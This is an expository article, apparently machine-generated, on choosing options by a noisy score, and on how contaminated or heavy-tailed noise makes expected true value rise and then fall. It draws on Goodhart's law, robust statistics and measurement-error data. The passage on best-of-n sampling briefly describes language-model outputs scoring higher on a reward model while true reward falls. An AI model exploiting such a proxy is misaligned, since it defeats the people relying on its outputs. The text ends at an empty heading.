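# Contaminated noise and the rise and fall of expected true value as the selected score increases

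## Choosing by a noisy score: the basic model and its three curves

Selection on a noisy score means choosing the option with the highest measured score, where each score equals the option's true value plus some error. Health agencies do this when they fund the treatment with the best trial result. Developers of language models do it when they generate many answers to a question and keep the one that an automatic grader rates highest. A high score usually suggests a high true value, but the true value tends to be lower than the score because part of the score is luck. Statisticians call error contaminated when it is small nearly all the time but occasionally very large. Under contaminated error, an option's expected true value can rise with its score up to a point and then fall as the score increases further.

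### The model

Suppose a government agency runs randomized trials on 2,000 health interventions to promote the best of them, an example from Neyman (2023), *How much do you believe your results?*. Each intervention has a true quality, in a unit such as healthy years of life gained per ten thousand dollars. These qualities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). The trials are unbiased, so the results of one trial repeated many times would average out to the true quality. But the trials are small, and a single result differs from the true quality by an error that also follows N(0, 1).

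Write V for the true value of an option, X for the noise (the error in measuring it) and U for the score:

U = V + X

The agency sees U but not V or X. It knows how values and errors are distributed, so it can work out what a given score implies. The prior mean, which is the average of V before anyone sees a score, is 0 here. V and X are independent, so the error does not depend on how good the option is.

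### Three curves

"How much is a high score worth?" is an ambiguous question, and the answers can differ in shape.

The pointwise curve is the expected true value of an option whose score is exactly u:

m(u) = E[V | U = u]

An official who has one trial result and wants to know what to expect from that intervention would use this curve.

An agency that approves everything above a bar needs the threshold curve, the average true value of all options that score at least t:

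M(t) = E[V | U ≥ t]

Much of the theory uses this form of selection, including Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*.

The best-of-n curve shows how the expected true value of the highest-scoring of n independent candidates changes as n grows. It is useful for deciding whether to run more trials, or generate more answers, before picking the winner. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied this procedure to language models. They generated n answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score from a reward model, which scores another model's outputs as a stand-in for human judgement.

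The threshold curve, M(t), averages m over all scores above t, weighted by how common each score is. The best-of-n curve averages m over the distribution of the top score among n candidates. Averaging m is enough here because, once the official knows an option's score, learning that it beat n − 1 independent rivals adds no information about its value. So if m rises everywhere, both curves do too.

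When m falls somewhere, the three can part ways. Differentiating M gives

M′(t) = [f(t) / P(U ≥ t)] · [M(t) − m(t)]

where f is the density of the scores. The threshold curve therefore falls exactly where an option right at the bar is worth more than the average option above it. If m climbs to a single peak and then declines for good, M turns down at a lower number than m does, because at the peak of m everything above the bar is already worse than what sits on it.

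### The all-normal case

Let τ be the standard deviation of the true values and σ that of the noise, so that the score has variance s² = τ² + σ². Given a score u, a true value v requires an error of u − v, and the probability density of v is proportional to

exp(−v² / 2τ²) · exp(−(u − v)² / 2σ²)

Completing the square in v turns this into a normal density centred on

m(u) = u · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The curve is a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the share of the score's variance that comes from true value. In the agency's case, τ = σ = 1 and m(u) = u/2, so an intervention that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are luck. If an official asks how far to believe the results, Neyman's answer is "fifty percent". With noise three times as wide (σ = 3), the slope drops to 1/10, and a score of 10 implies an expected quality of only 1.

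The factor of one half applies to raw units. The factor is different when score and quality are each measured in standard deviations, as a commenter on Neyman's post pointed out in correcting an older essay. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so a score of 4 is 2.83 standard deviations above the mean score, while the expected quality of 2 is 2 standard deviations above the mean quality. The factor is then the correlation between score and quality, which is about 0.71, the square root of one half.

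Because m is a straight line with positive slope, the other two curves rise too. Interventions that clear a bar of 0 have an average quality of 0.56; for a bar of 2 the figure is 1.32, and for a bar of 4 it is 2.21. The best-of-n curve flattens as n grows but never turns:

| Candidates (n) | Expected top score | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
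| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

For the agency's 2,000 trials, the top score averages about 4.9 and the winner's true quality about 2.4. The intervention with the highest true quality is at about 3.4, and the agency will usually miss it. Still, no rule that uses only the scores does better than choosing the highest one. Each extra unit of score adds half a unit of expected value, whether the score is 1 or 10, so selecting for higher scores always raises the expected value.

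### Regressional Goodhart

The shortfall between score and value is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant divide the law into four mechanisms. The one here is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on a proxy selects for both the true goal and the difference between the proxy and the goal. They model the proxy as the goal plus normal noise. They call this mechanism the most fundamental of the four because only a measure with no error avoids it.

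Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper's simplest illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three alternatives that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each with an independent N(0, 1) error and picks the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst is disappointed by 0.85 on average. If the true values vary as the agency's do, the best of three scores 1.20 on average and is worth half that, 0.60.

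*Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman, 2025) fitted a model of this kind, true effect plus normal error, to 18,368 trials from the Cochrane database of systematic reviews, then used a synthetic copy of the database in which every true effect was known. Across all the synthetic trials, the estimates overstated the size of the effect by 0.10 on average, on a scale where the median treatment effect is 0.28. Among statistically significant results, which are selected by a threshold, the overstatement was 0.21. Shrinking each estimate toward zero, much as m(u) does, brought it to −0.01. Because the synthetic copy contains only normal errors, the exercise measures ordinary regression toward the mean and cannot detect gross errors.

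Gelman (2026) states in *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer overestimates what the choice will deliver, but that this does not make the choice a bad one. With normal values and normal noise, correcting the estimate does not change the ranking, so the agency should cut its forecast in half and still pick the highest score.

Gao and colleagues proved the straight-line formula for normal values with normal noise, and an approximate version for noise confined to a very narrow range. They reasoned that if this kind of regressional Goodhart were the only effect, true reward would rise whenever the proxy score rose. In their experiments, true reward rose and then fell, so either the noise had some other distribution or another mechanism was at work. They thought the latter more likely, namely that the reward model failed on answers unlike those it was trained on.

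### Light and heavy tails

What other distributions of noise might do depends largely on their tails, meaning how fast the probability of an extreme error shrinks as the error grows. Writers use "heavy-tailed" loosely, sometimes for one particular distribution and sometimes for any with infinite variance. Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022), in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, take the exponential distribution as the dividing line. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every μ > 0,

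lim sup P(X > x) / e^(−μx) = ∞ as x → ∞

and light-tailed otherwise. In words, a heavy tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, however slow.

The normal distribution is light-tailed because its tail shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with density 1/[π(1 + x²)], is heavy-tailed because its tail shrinks only like 1/(πx). If a standard normal error exceeds 10, the chance that it also exceeds 11 is about 1 in 40,000, compared with 91 percent for a Cauchy error. A light-tailed distribution can still be wide enough to produce enormous errors often, as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 does.

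The tails of the two distributions determine how much of a high score is likely to come from value and how much from noise. Suppose V and X are both N(0, 1) and the score V + X is 4. An even split, V = 2 and X = 2, is about 55 times as likely as V = 0 and X = 4, because under a normal density one large deviation is far less likely than two moderate ones. If the noise is Cauchy instead, V = 0 and X = 4 is about twice as likely as the even split. Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describe the contrast in these terms and warn that normal toy models mislead, since most real quantities have heavier tails.

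The later paper *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) contains a theorem for light-tailed noise. Let X be independent of V, and let P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) go to zero as t grows, a condition slightly stricter than having a light tail. Then for any V with a finite mean and no upper bound, the threshold curve M(t) grows without limit. If the noise is sufficiently heavy-tailed, the curve instead falls back to the prior mean. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar division in the correlation between measure and goal. As selection becomes stricter, this correlation weakens only very slowly under normal error but can turn negative under power-law error.

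The theorem for light tails assumes that error is independent of true value, but real errors often depend on it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of ambitious plans, which probably vary more in true value and are harder to evaluate. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and finds that the relationship between true value and error can matter as much as how heavy the tail is. In one of its examples, large errors go with low true values, and a lighter tail makes true value fall faster as the score rises.

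Even with independence, the theorem determines only the threshold curve's limit, and a curve that eventually goes to infinity may first drop a long way. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 come from N(0, 1) and the other comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. This mixture is light-tailed, so the theorem applies. Yet if V comes from N(0, 1), the expected true value falls from about 1.87 for an option that scores 4 to about 0.08 for one that scores 7. It does not return to 1.87 until the score reaches roughly 189.

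Neyman let the standard deviation of each trial's noise vary at random, mostly between 1 and 3 but with no upper limit. He found that expected quality peaked at 0.57, at a score of about 2.8, then fell as the score increased and did not rise again.

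## Contaminated noise: two normals, random spread and heavy-tailed errors

The noise in the last two examples came from normal distributions of more than one width. Statisticians have modelled contaminated error with such mixtures since the nineteenth century. In the simplest version, each error has one of two sources. With probability 1 − ε it comes from the core, a narrow distribution with density g. With probability ε it comes from the contaminating component, a wide distribution with density h. The density of the noise is then

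f(x) = (1 − ε) · g(x) + ε · h(x)

The mixture weight is ε. Each error comes entirely from one of the two sources, and someone who reads a score does not know which. If every error were instead the sum of a narrow normal error and a wide one, the result would be another normal distribution, and the straight-line formula for m(u) would still hold.

The contaminating component represents what statisticians call gross errors. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, lists misplaced decimal points, copying mistakes and readings taken from a member of the wrong population as examples. Among the error rates he collected, a spot check of medical data in one clinic found 8 to 12 percent, and a study of seismogram readings found 5 percent certainly wrong and another 2 percent suspect. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10 percent is typical, though he also cites a set of about 3,000 industrial data points in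 which an experienced analyst found nothing wrong.

### Tukey's contaminated normal

The American statistician John Tukey made the model famous with a 1960 survey of sampling from contaminated distributions. His core was N(0, 1) and his contaminating component was N(0, 9), a normal distribution three times as wide. Newcomb had already modelled measurement errors as a mixture of normals in 1886, as Huber (2002) notes in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*. Tukey's contribution was to show how much harm a small amount of contamination can do.

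His example came from an old dispute about how to measure the spread of observations. The standard deviation squares each observation's distance from the centre, while the mean absolute deviation averages the distances. The astronomer Arthur Eddington noted in 1914 that the mean absolute deviation could work better in practice. Ronald Fisher answered in 1920 that with strictly normal data the mean absolute deviation is only 88 percent as efficient, so it needs about 114 observations to match the standard deviation's precision with 100.

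Tukey found that a contamination of 0.8 percent is enough to reverse the ranking. Huber later corrected this figure to 0.18 percent, and Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, put it at 0.175 percent, or about one observation in 570. By their formulas, the mean absolute deviation is about 35 percent more efficient than the standard deviation at Tukey's 0.8 percent.

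The threshold is so low because the precision of the standard deviation depends on the fourth power of the errors, and tripling an error multiplies its fourth power by 81. When ε = 0.00175, contamination raises the variance of the errors by only 1.4 percent but their average fourth power by 14 percent. Yet about five in six samples of 100 observations would contain no contaminated observation. Tukey argued that statisticians should worry most about "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", since they would notice anything worse.

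In 1964 Peter Huber generalised the model. He kept the normal core and a known ε but let the contaminating component be any distribution H:

F = (1 − ε) · Φ + ε · H

where Φ is the standard normal distribution. Huber wanted an estimate of the centre that would hold up under the worst possible H, and the worst case has exponential tails, which is also the borderline case for whether m(u) falls. For someone choosing by a noisy score, Huber's version separates two things that are easy to run together. The weight ε determines how often gross errors occur, and H determines how large they can get.

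### When a mixture has a heavy tail

The core contributes almost nothing far from zero, so the tail of a mixture is about ε times the tail of its contaminating component. With Tukey's two normals, the probability of an error above x shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/18). This is much slower than the core's e^(−x²/2) but still faster than any exponential, so the mixture is light-tailed. Any mixture of finitely many normals is also light-tailed, however wide they are.

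Now replace the wide normal with a standard Cauchy distribution. The probability of an error above x shrinks like ε/(πx). Making ε smaller scales this probability down but does not change how fast it shrinks, so the mixture is heavy-tailed for every ε above 0. Two other common choices behave the same way. A Pareto distribution with exponent α gives P(X > x) = (k/x)^α for x above some minimum k. Student's t distribution is bell-shaped, with a density proportional to

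(1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν + 1)/2)

and a tail that shrinks like x^(−ν). The parameter ν is the number of degrees of freedom. When ν = 1 the distribution is the Cauchy, and as ν grows it approaches the normal.

Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2024), in *Posterior Robustness with Milder Conditions*, use a normal core with a heavy-tailed second component for regression, the fitting of a line to data. In their model an outlying observation comes from the second component alone and does not depend on the line, whereas in U = V + X a gross error is added to the true value. The difference matters little to a chooser when gross errors are far larger than true values, because the score then contains almost no information about V in either case.

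Kurtosis does not separate light tails from heavy ones, though analysts often use it to judge tails. It is the average fourth power of the error divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher value is supposed to indicate heavier tails. The mixture in the previous section, which draws one error in 100 from a normal ten times as wide as the core, has a light tail and a kurtosis of about 77. Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom has a heavy tail, but its kurtosis is only 4.

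### How alike the samples look

Suppose ε = 0.01 and the core is N(0, 1). The contaminating component is either N(0, 9) or a Cauchy distribution scaled so that half of its errors lie within 2 of zero, as about half of those from N(0, 9) do. The table gives the number of errors per million that exceed a given size in either direction.

| Size of error | No contamination | 1% from N(0, 9) | 1% from the Cauchy |
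|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 45,500 | 50,100 | 50,000 |
| Above 3 | 2,700 | 5,800 | 6,400 |
| Above 5 | 0.6 | 960 | 2,400 |
| Above 10 | under 0.001 | 9 | 1,260 |
| Above 20 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 630 |
| Above 100 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 130 |

A sample of 100 errors from either mixture contains about five above 2 and usually none or one above 3. The Cauchy component produces an error above 10 in only 12 percent of such samples. If a coin toss decides which mixture generates the 100 errors, no statistical test can identify the mixture correctly more than about 60 percent of the time. With 10,000 errors, the mixtures are easy to tell apart because the Cauchy component produces about 13 errors above 10 and the wide normal usually produces none.

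Further out, the mixtures differ greatly. An error above 20 occurs about once in 1,600 draws from the mixture with a Cauchy component and about once in 4 trillion draws from the mixture of two normals. So an agency that has checked 100 past errors cannot tell whether expected true value will recover at extreme scores, as it does with two normals, or return to the prior mean, as it does with a Cauchy component.

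### Noise with a random spread

Instead of taking one of two values, the standard deviation of the noise may vary continuously from one error to the next. Write

X = S · Z

where Z is a standard normal variable and S is a random standard deviation, independent of Z. Statisticians call the distribution of X a scale mixture of normals. Neyman's trials with varying noise belong to this family, and so does Tukey's contaminated normal, in which S is either 1 or 3.

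One rule decides which scale mixtures have heavy tails: X is heavy-tailed exactly when its variance, S², is heavy-tailed. To see why, note that a variable has a heavy right tail exactly when the average of e^(tX) is infinite for every t > 0. For a fixed S, the average of e^(tX) over the normal draw is e^(t²S²/2). Averaging over S as well gives

E[e^(tX)] = E[e^(t²S²/2)]

The right-hand side is infinite for every t > 0 exactly when S² has a heavy tail. If S has an upper limit, as it does with two normals, X has a light tail.

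An exponentially distributed variance has a tail on the dividing line, which counts as light. In *Representation for the Gauss-Laplace Transmutation*, Ding and Blitzstein (2015) give two short proofs that an exponential variance with mean 2 produces the Laplace distribution, whose density is ½e^(−|x|). The identity above also gives this result directly, because for t between −1 and 1 its right-hand side is 1/(1 − t²), which is the average of e^(tx) under the Laplace distribution.

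An exponential standard deviation sounds like nearly the same assumption, but it gives a heavier tail. A theorem in *Random Scaling of Gumbel Risks*, by Dębicki, Farkas and Hashorva (2013), covers products of two independent positive variables. If their tails shrink roughly like exp(−L₁x^p₁) and exp(−L₂x^p₂), for positive constants L₁ and L₂, then the tail of the product has the exponent p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂). An exponential standard deviation has p₁ = 1 and a normal draw has p₂ = 2, so the exponent is 2/3. When the standard deviation has a mean of 1, the probability of an error above x shrinks, to leading order, like

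exp(−1.5 · x^(2/3))

This is a stretched exponential, which eventually shrinks more slowly than any ordinary exponential. Its form comes from the most likely way to get a large error. A standard deviation of s and a normal draw of x/s produce an error of x, with probability roughly exp(−s − (x/s)²/2), which is highest at s = x^(2/3). An error of 27, for instance, most likely combines a standard deviation near 9 with a normal draw near 3.

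Student's t distribution arises when the variance follows an inverse-gamma distribution, or equivalently when the precision, 1/S², follows a gamma distribution. In *A Robust BGe Score for Gaussian Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, Grzegorczyk (2026) builds both this case and the two-normal case into one method for learning networks of dependence from data with outliers.

| What is random | Resulting noise | Tail shrinks roughly like | Type of tail |
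|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation is 1 or 3 | Contaminated normal | e^(−x²/18) | Light |
| Variance is exponential, mean 2 | Laplace | e^(−x) | Light |
| Standard deviation is exponential, mean 1 | Stretched exponential | e^(−1.5x^(2/3)) | Heavy |
| Variance is inverse-gamma | Student's t | x^(−ν) | Heavy |

### Errors in 41,000 measurements

In *Not Normal*, the physicist David Bailey (2016) studied the tails of real errors using 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities. Earlier studies had covered a few thousand measurements at most. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements with stated uncertainties. Bailey took the medical results from Cochrane reviews and the physics results from standard reference tables. He also included interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same thing without knowing one another's results.

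Because the true values are mostly unknown, Bailey compared the measurements of each quantity with one another. For two measurements x₁ and x₂ with stated uncertainties u₁ and u₂, he calculated

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If errors were normal and scientists stated their uncertainties correctly, z would exceed 5 in about one pair in 1.75 million. These "5-sigma" disagreements were far more common in every field. The last column of the table gives the degrees of freedom of the Student's t distribution that best fit each field.

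| Field | Quantities | Measurements | z above 5 | z above 10 | Fitted ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 617 | 14,097 | 12% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
| Nuclear physics | 1,437 | 12,380 | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 864 | 8,469 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 310 | 5,580 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| If errors were normal | | | 0.00006% | 0% | ∞ |
| If errors were Cauchy | | | 13% | 6.3% | 1 |

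Bailey tried many other functions, and Student's t fitted by far the best. He estimated that the errors of individual measurements have slightly heavier tails than the differences between pairs, with ν between 1.5 and 2.8.

Tukey's mixture is too mild to produce these figures. Even if every error came from a normal three times as wide as the stated uncertainty, z would exceed 10 in only 0.09 percent of pairs, less than a third of the lowest rate in the table. Hampel had already called Tukey's amounts of contamination realistic but their spread too small. A mixture of several much wider normals could match the table and would still be light-tailed. Bailey's data therefore show that gross errors are common and very large, but they cannot show how the tail behaves beyond the largest errors observed.

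Some of those errors were enormous. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 becquerels per kilogram, with an uncertainty of 0.82, when the true value was about 31. Others came from careful work. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted value, and it took eight years to find the mistaken assumption that caused the error.

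Bailey rejects several simpler explanations. Publication bias could not turn normal errors into these tails, because journals would have to reject millions of studies to produce one false 5-sigma result. If all scientists understated their uncertainties by the same factor, the distribution of z would be wider but still normal. Bailey instead proposes a scale mixture. Researchers check their results for consistency and usually catch large errors, so the variance of the errors that survive roughly follows an inverse-gamma distribution. The value of ν then depends on the number of truly independent checks, and the low values he found suggest that there are few. This model already assumes that undetected problems come in all sizes, with frequencies that follow a power law. Bailey supports this assumption by analogy with software errors, power cuts and industrial accidents, but the analogy is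 suggestive rather than direct evidence about measurements.

A large z can reflect a real difference between studies rather than measurement error in the sense of X. In medicine, two trials may disagree because they studied different patients. The largest inconsistency in the medical data concerns fever after two types of whooping-cough vaccine, and Bailey thinks that differences in the study populations and in the definition of minor side effects probably explain it. His medical figures therefore give a reason to doubt, but do not refute, the normal errors that van Zwet and colleagues assumed for trials from the same database. The physics data, by contrast, probably understate how often large errors occur. Measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, which suggests that scientists' expectations influence their results.

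Tails also vary with the conditions of measurement. Hampel cites Harold Jeffreys's analysis of nine long series of careful observations, each made under uniform conditions. The errors fitted Student's t with 5 to 9 degrees of freedom (ν). In Bailey's data, ν was about 10 when six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as length and mass, but about 2 when the same laboratories measured chemical quantities such as the mercury in salmon.

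## Why the curve bends: a high score raises the odds of a gross error

Very high scores come mostly from the wide contaminating component of the noise, so a higher score makes it less likely that the error came from the core. A higher score also raises the option's expected true value if the error did come from the core. Where the first effect outweighs the second, overall expected true value falls as the score rises.

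### Labelled trials

In a variation on the health agency's 2,000 trials, Neyman gives half of them noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half noise with a standard deviation of 3. The agency knows which trials are which. As before, a precise trial's expected quality is half its score, and a noisy trial's is a tenth of its score.

Nearly all the highest scores come from the noisy trials, more than 20 of which score above 6. The agency should still pass over these trials, because the highest-scoring of the 1,000 precise trials has an expected quality of about 2.3, while the highest-scoring noisy trial has an expected quality of only about 1.0. Even if the noisy group's interventions were better on average by one standard deviation, the best prospect would usually still come from the precise group.

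Within each group, a higher score is always better news. The bend appears only when the labels are missing.

### The curve for two normals

Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the contaminating component. A score with core noise has variance s² = τ² + σ², and a score with a gross error has variance s₁² = τ² + σ₁². If the official knew the component, one of two slopes would apply:

b₀ = τ² / s² for core noise

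b₁ = τ² / s₁² for a gross error

These are the shares of the score to believe in each case. For Neyman's trials they are 0.5 and 0.1.

To find the probability w(u) that the noise came from the core, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each component by the density of the score under that component. Up to a shared constant, the densities are

p₀(u) = (1/s) · exp(−u² / 2s²)

p₁(u) = (1/s₁) · exp(−u² / 2s₁²)

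and therefore

w(u) = (1 − ε) · p₀(u) / [(1 − ε) · p₀(u) + ε · p₁(u)]

The behaviour of w is easier to see in the odds of a gross error, which are the ratio of 1 − w(u) to w(u):

odds(u) = [ε / (1 − ε)] · (s / s₁) · exp(k · u² / 2), where k = 1/s² − 1/s₁²

Because the exponent contains the square of the score, the odds of a gross error barely change when the score is near zero, then climb very fast as it grows. At a score of zero, the odds are lower than the prior odds ε/(1 − ε), because a wide distribution puts less of its probability near the centre. A score near zero is therefore mild evidence that the measurement was clean.

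Once the component is given, everything is normal, so expected true value is the average of the two straight lines, weighted by their probabilities:

m(u) = w(u) · b₀ · u + [1 − w(u)] · b₁ · u

Write b(u) for the average share to believe, w(u) · b₀ + [1 − w(u)] · b₁. Then m(u) = b(u) · u, and the curve falls wherever b shrinks by a larger percentage than u grows. Differentiating gives the slope:

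m′(u) = b(u) − (u² / τ²) · (b₀ − b₁)² · w(u) · [1 − w(u)]

The term b(u) is what an extra unit of score would add to the expected true value if the odds of a gross error stayed the same. The amount subtracted from it accounts for the rise in those odds as the score increases. For a given score, this amount is largest when w is one half, meaning the official thinks either component is equally likely to have produced the noise. When w is close to 0 or 1, a slightly higher score hardly changes the official's judgment, so the amount subtracted is close to zero.

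### Half the trials three times as noisy

Neyman next supposes that the official has the 2,000 scores without the labels and knows only that half the trials had noise of 1 and half had noise of 3. With ε = 0.5, s² = 2 and s₁² = 10, the probability of a precise trial is

w(u) = 1 / (1 + 0.447 · e^(0.2u²))

| Score | Probability that the trial was precise | Quality if precise | Quality if noisy | Expected quality |
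|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2.6 | 37% | 1.30 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 27% | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8% | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 4.5 | 4% | 2.25 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As the score rises from 2 to 4, the official's probability that the trial was precise falls from one half to about one in twelve. Expected quality peaks at 0.64 when the score is 2.6, then falls to a low of 0.52 when the score is about 4.5. At a score of 3.5, b(u) is 0.16 and the loss from doubt is 0.27, so expected quality falls at a rate of about 0.10 per unit of score.

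The curve then turns up again. Above a score of 6, the official is already practically certain that the trial was noisy, so a higher score can barely reduce trust in it further, and each extra unit of score adds a tenth of a unit to expected quality. Expected quality passes its earlier peak at a score of about 6.4. The curve eventually rises for every mixture of two normals, because the share of the score to believe cannot fall below b₁.

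Despite the dip, the official should still pick the highest-scoring intervention here. Its score, the highest of 2,000, is about 10, which gives an expected quality of 1.0, higher than at the first peak. The dip matters for rankings lower down, where an intervention that scores 4.5 has no higher expected quality than one that scores 1.6. The missing labels matter far more, because they cut the expected quality of the best choice from 2.3 to 1.0.

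The best choice does change if the noisier trials have noise of 10, a variant that Neyman also plots. The official should then expect an intervention's quality to be only 1/101 of its score if that score came from a noisy trial. Expected quality peaks at 0.77 for a score of 2.4, drops to 0.06 near a score of 6, and returns to 0.77 only at a score of 78. The highest score in the batch would be about 33, with an expected quality of only 0.32, so an intervention that scored 2.4 is the better choice.

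### Rare gross errors still produce a dip

Real gross errors are usually much rarer than one in two. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the example of an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users. An estimated improvement of 2 percent, give or take 1, is persuasive, but an estimate of 50 percent with the same margin suggests that someone set up the experiment wrongly. The margin covers sampling error, which is close to normal, but not mistakes in implementation.

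It might seem that making such mistakes rare enough would straighten the curve. It does so only over the range of ordinary scores. For any two normal components of unequal width, a small enough ε always produces a dip. To see why, take the score u* at which the two components are equally likely, so that w = 1/2. Setting the odds to 1 gives

u*² = (2/k) · ln[(1 − ε) · s₁ / (ε · s)]

As ε shrinks, the logarithm grows without limit, and u* grows with it. Since b₀ − b₁ equals τ²k, the slope at this point is

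m′(u*) = (b₀ + b₁)/2 − (b₀ − b₁) · k · u*² / 4

On the right-hand side, only u* depends on ε. When ε is small enough, u* is large enough to make the slope negative. The curve rises at zero and eventually rises with slope b₁, so in between it must peak, fall and start rising again.

The rarer gross errors are, the higher the scores the official keeps trusting, and the further expected quality falls when that trust ends. It falls from roughly b₀ · u* a little below u* to roughly b₁ · u* a little above it. This fall also happens over a narrower range of scores as u* grows, because the odds of a gross error change faster there. With Neyman's noise levels of 1 and 3, expected quality falls from 0.64 to 0.52 when ε is one half, and from 1.89 to 0.73 when ε is one in a hundred.

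A dip may occur only at scores too high to arise in practice. Suppose the components have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and τ = 1. A dip then appears only if ε is below roughly one in 400 million, and it occurs at scores near 29, about 20 standard deviations above the average. Contamination produces a dip in practice when the wide component is much wider than the core and common enough to occur among the available options.

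Cunningham attributes the pattern to noise with a fatter tail than the signal. The light-tailed mixtures above can also produce it.

### Noise with no widest component

Neyman regards two fixed noise levels as unrealistic and replaces them with a continuous range. The logarithm of each trial's noise level follows a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.7, so the typical noise level is about 2 and there is no upper limit. The official again uses Bayes' rule, this time to work out a distribution of possible noise levels for each score, and then averages the share of the score to believe over that distribution.

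| Score | Noise of 1 or 3 | Noise of 1 or 10 | Log-normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

When noise levels follow a log-normal distribution, expected quality peaks at 0.57, at a score of about 2.8, then falls and never rises again. With only two noise levels, the worst an official can conclude from a huge score is that the trial came from the noisier group. With a log-normal spread, an even noisier kind of trial could always explain a higher score. When the score doubles from 10 to 20, the share of the score to believe falls from 3.4 percent to 1.1 percent, so expected quality drops by about a third.

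A quality of 0.57 is only at the 72nd percentile of all interventions, so no trial result can raise an intervention's expected quality into the top quarter. If the official picked four interventions at random, at least one would probably be better than the intervention with the most convincing result.

The *AISC team report*, by a 2023 AI Safety Camp team, plots a similar curve for errors whose spread varies differently from option to option. Each error is normal, with a standard deviation drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. This noise has a heavy tail, so expected true value should not rise again after it falls. The team tried two distributions of true value, one uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and one normal. With both, expected true value peaked at a modest score and then decayed toward the prior mean of 0.

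In the uniform case, expected true value is about 0.31 for a score of 0.5, 0.20 for a score of 1 and 0.15 for a score of 2. No option is worth more than 0.5, so a score of 2 must contain an error of at least 1.5, which is five times the average spread. Such a score gives much more information about the measurement's noise than about the option. For large scores u, expected true value declines slowly, roughly as u^(−1/3), so the score has to grow eightfold to halve it. In a variant with noise centred on several different values, the curve rises and falls more than once.

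### Other distributions of true value

Neyman's examples all assume normally distributed true values. In a comment on the post, Fabien Roger reported simulations with other distributions for both the true values and the noise. The top results could be trusted when the true values were larger than the noise or had a heavier tail, but not when the noise was larger or had the heavier tail. Neyman later cited these simulations as evidence that the surprising results hold whenever the noise has a heavier tail than the true values.

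Roger also found that expected quality was half the score whenever quality and noise had the same distribution, whatever that distribution was. This follows from symmetry. If V and X are independent and identically distributed, a given sum says exactly as much about one as about the other, so

E[V | U = u] = E[X | U = u] = u/2

Contaminated noise doesn't bend the curve if true values contain the same mixture of ordinary and extreme cases. An agency can rank interventions by score if it believes that one intervention in a hundred is ten times as variable as the rest, and that the same is true of measurements. In another of Roger's simulations, a trial's noise grew in proportion to the quality of the intervention. The top scores were reliable there too, because the noisiest trials tested the best interventions, though Roger called the assumption weird.

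Roger goes too far when he suggests that if noise is smaller than signal, even by a factor of two, an official can probably trust the trials blindly, whatever the shapes of the distributions. Suppose that true quality follows N(0, 1), that core noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and that one error in a thousand comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The overall standard deviation of the noise is 0.37, little more than a third of the standard deviation of true quality. Yet expected quality falls from 3.2 at a score of 4 to 0.06 at a score of 6. In a batch of 2,000 such trials, the chance that a gross error lifts at least one score above 5 is nearly one half. Roger did add that the comparison matters most in the tails. This qualification is essential because a standard deviation gives very little information about errors that occur once in a thousand measurements.

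### Surprising news and bond prices

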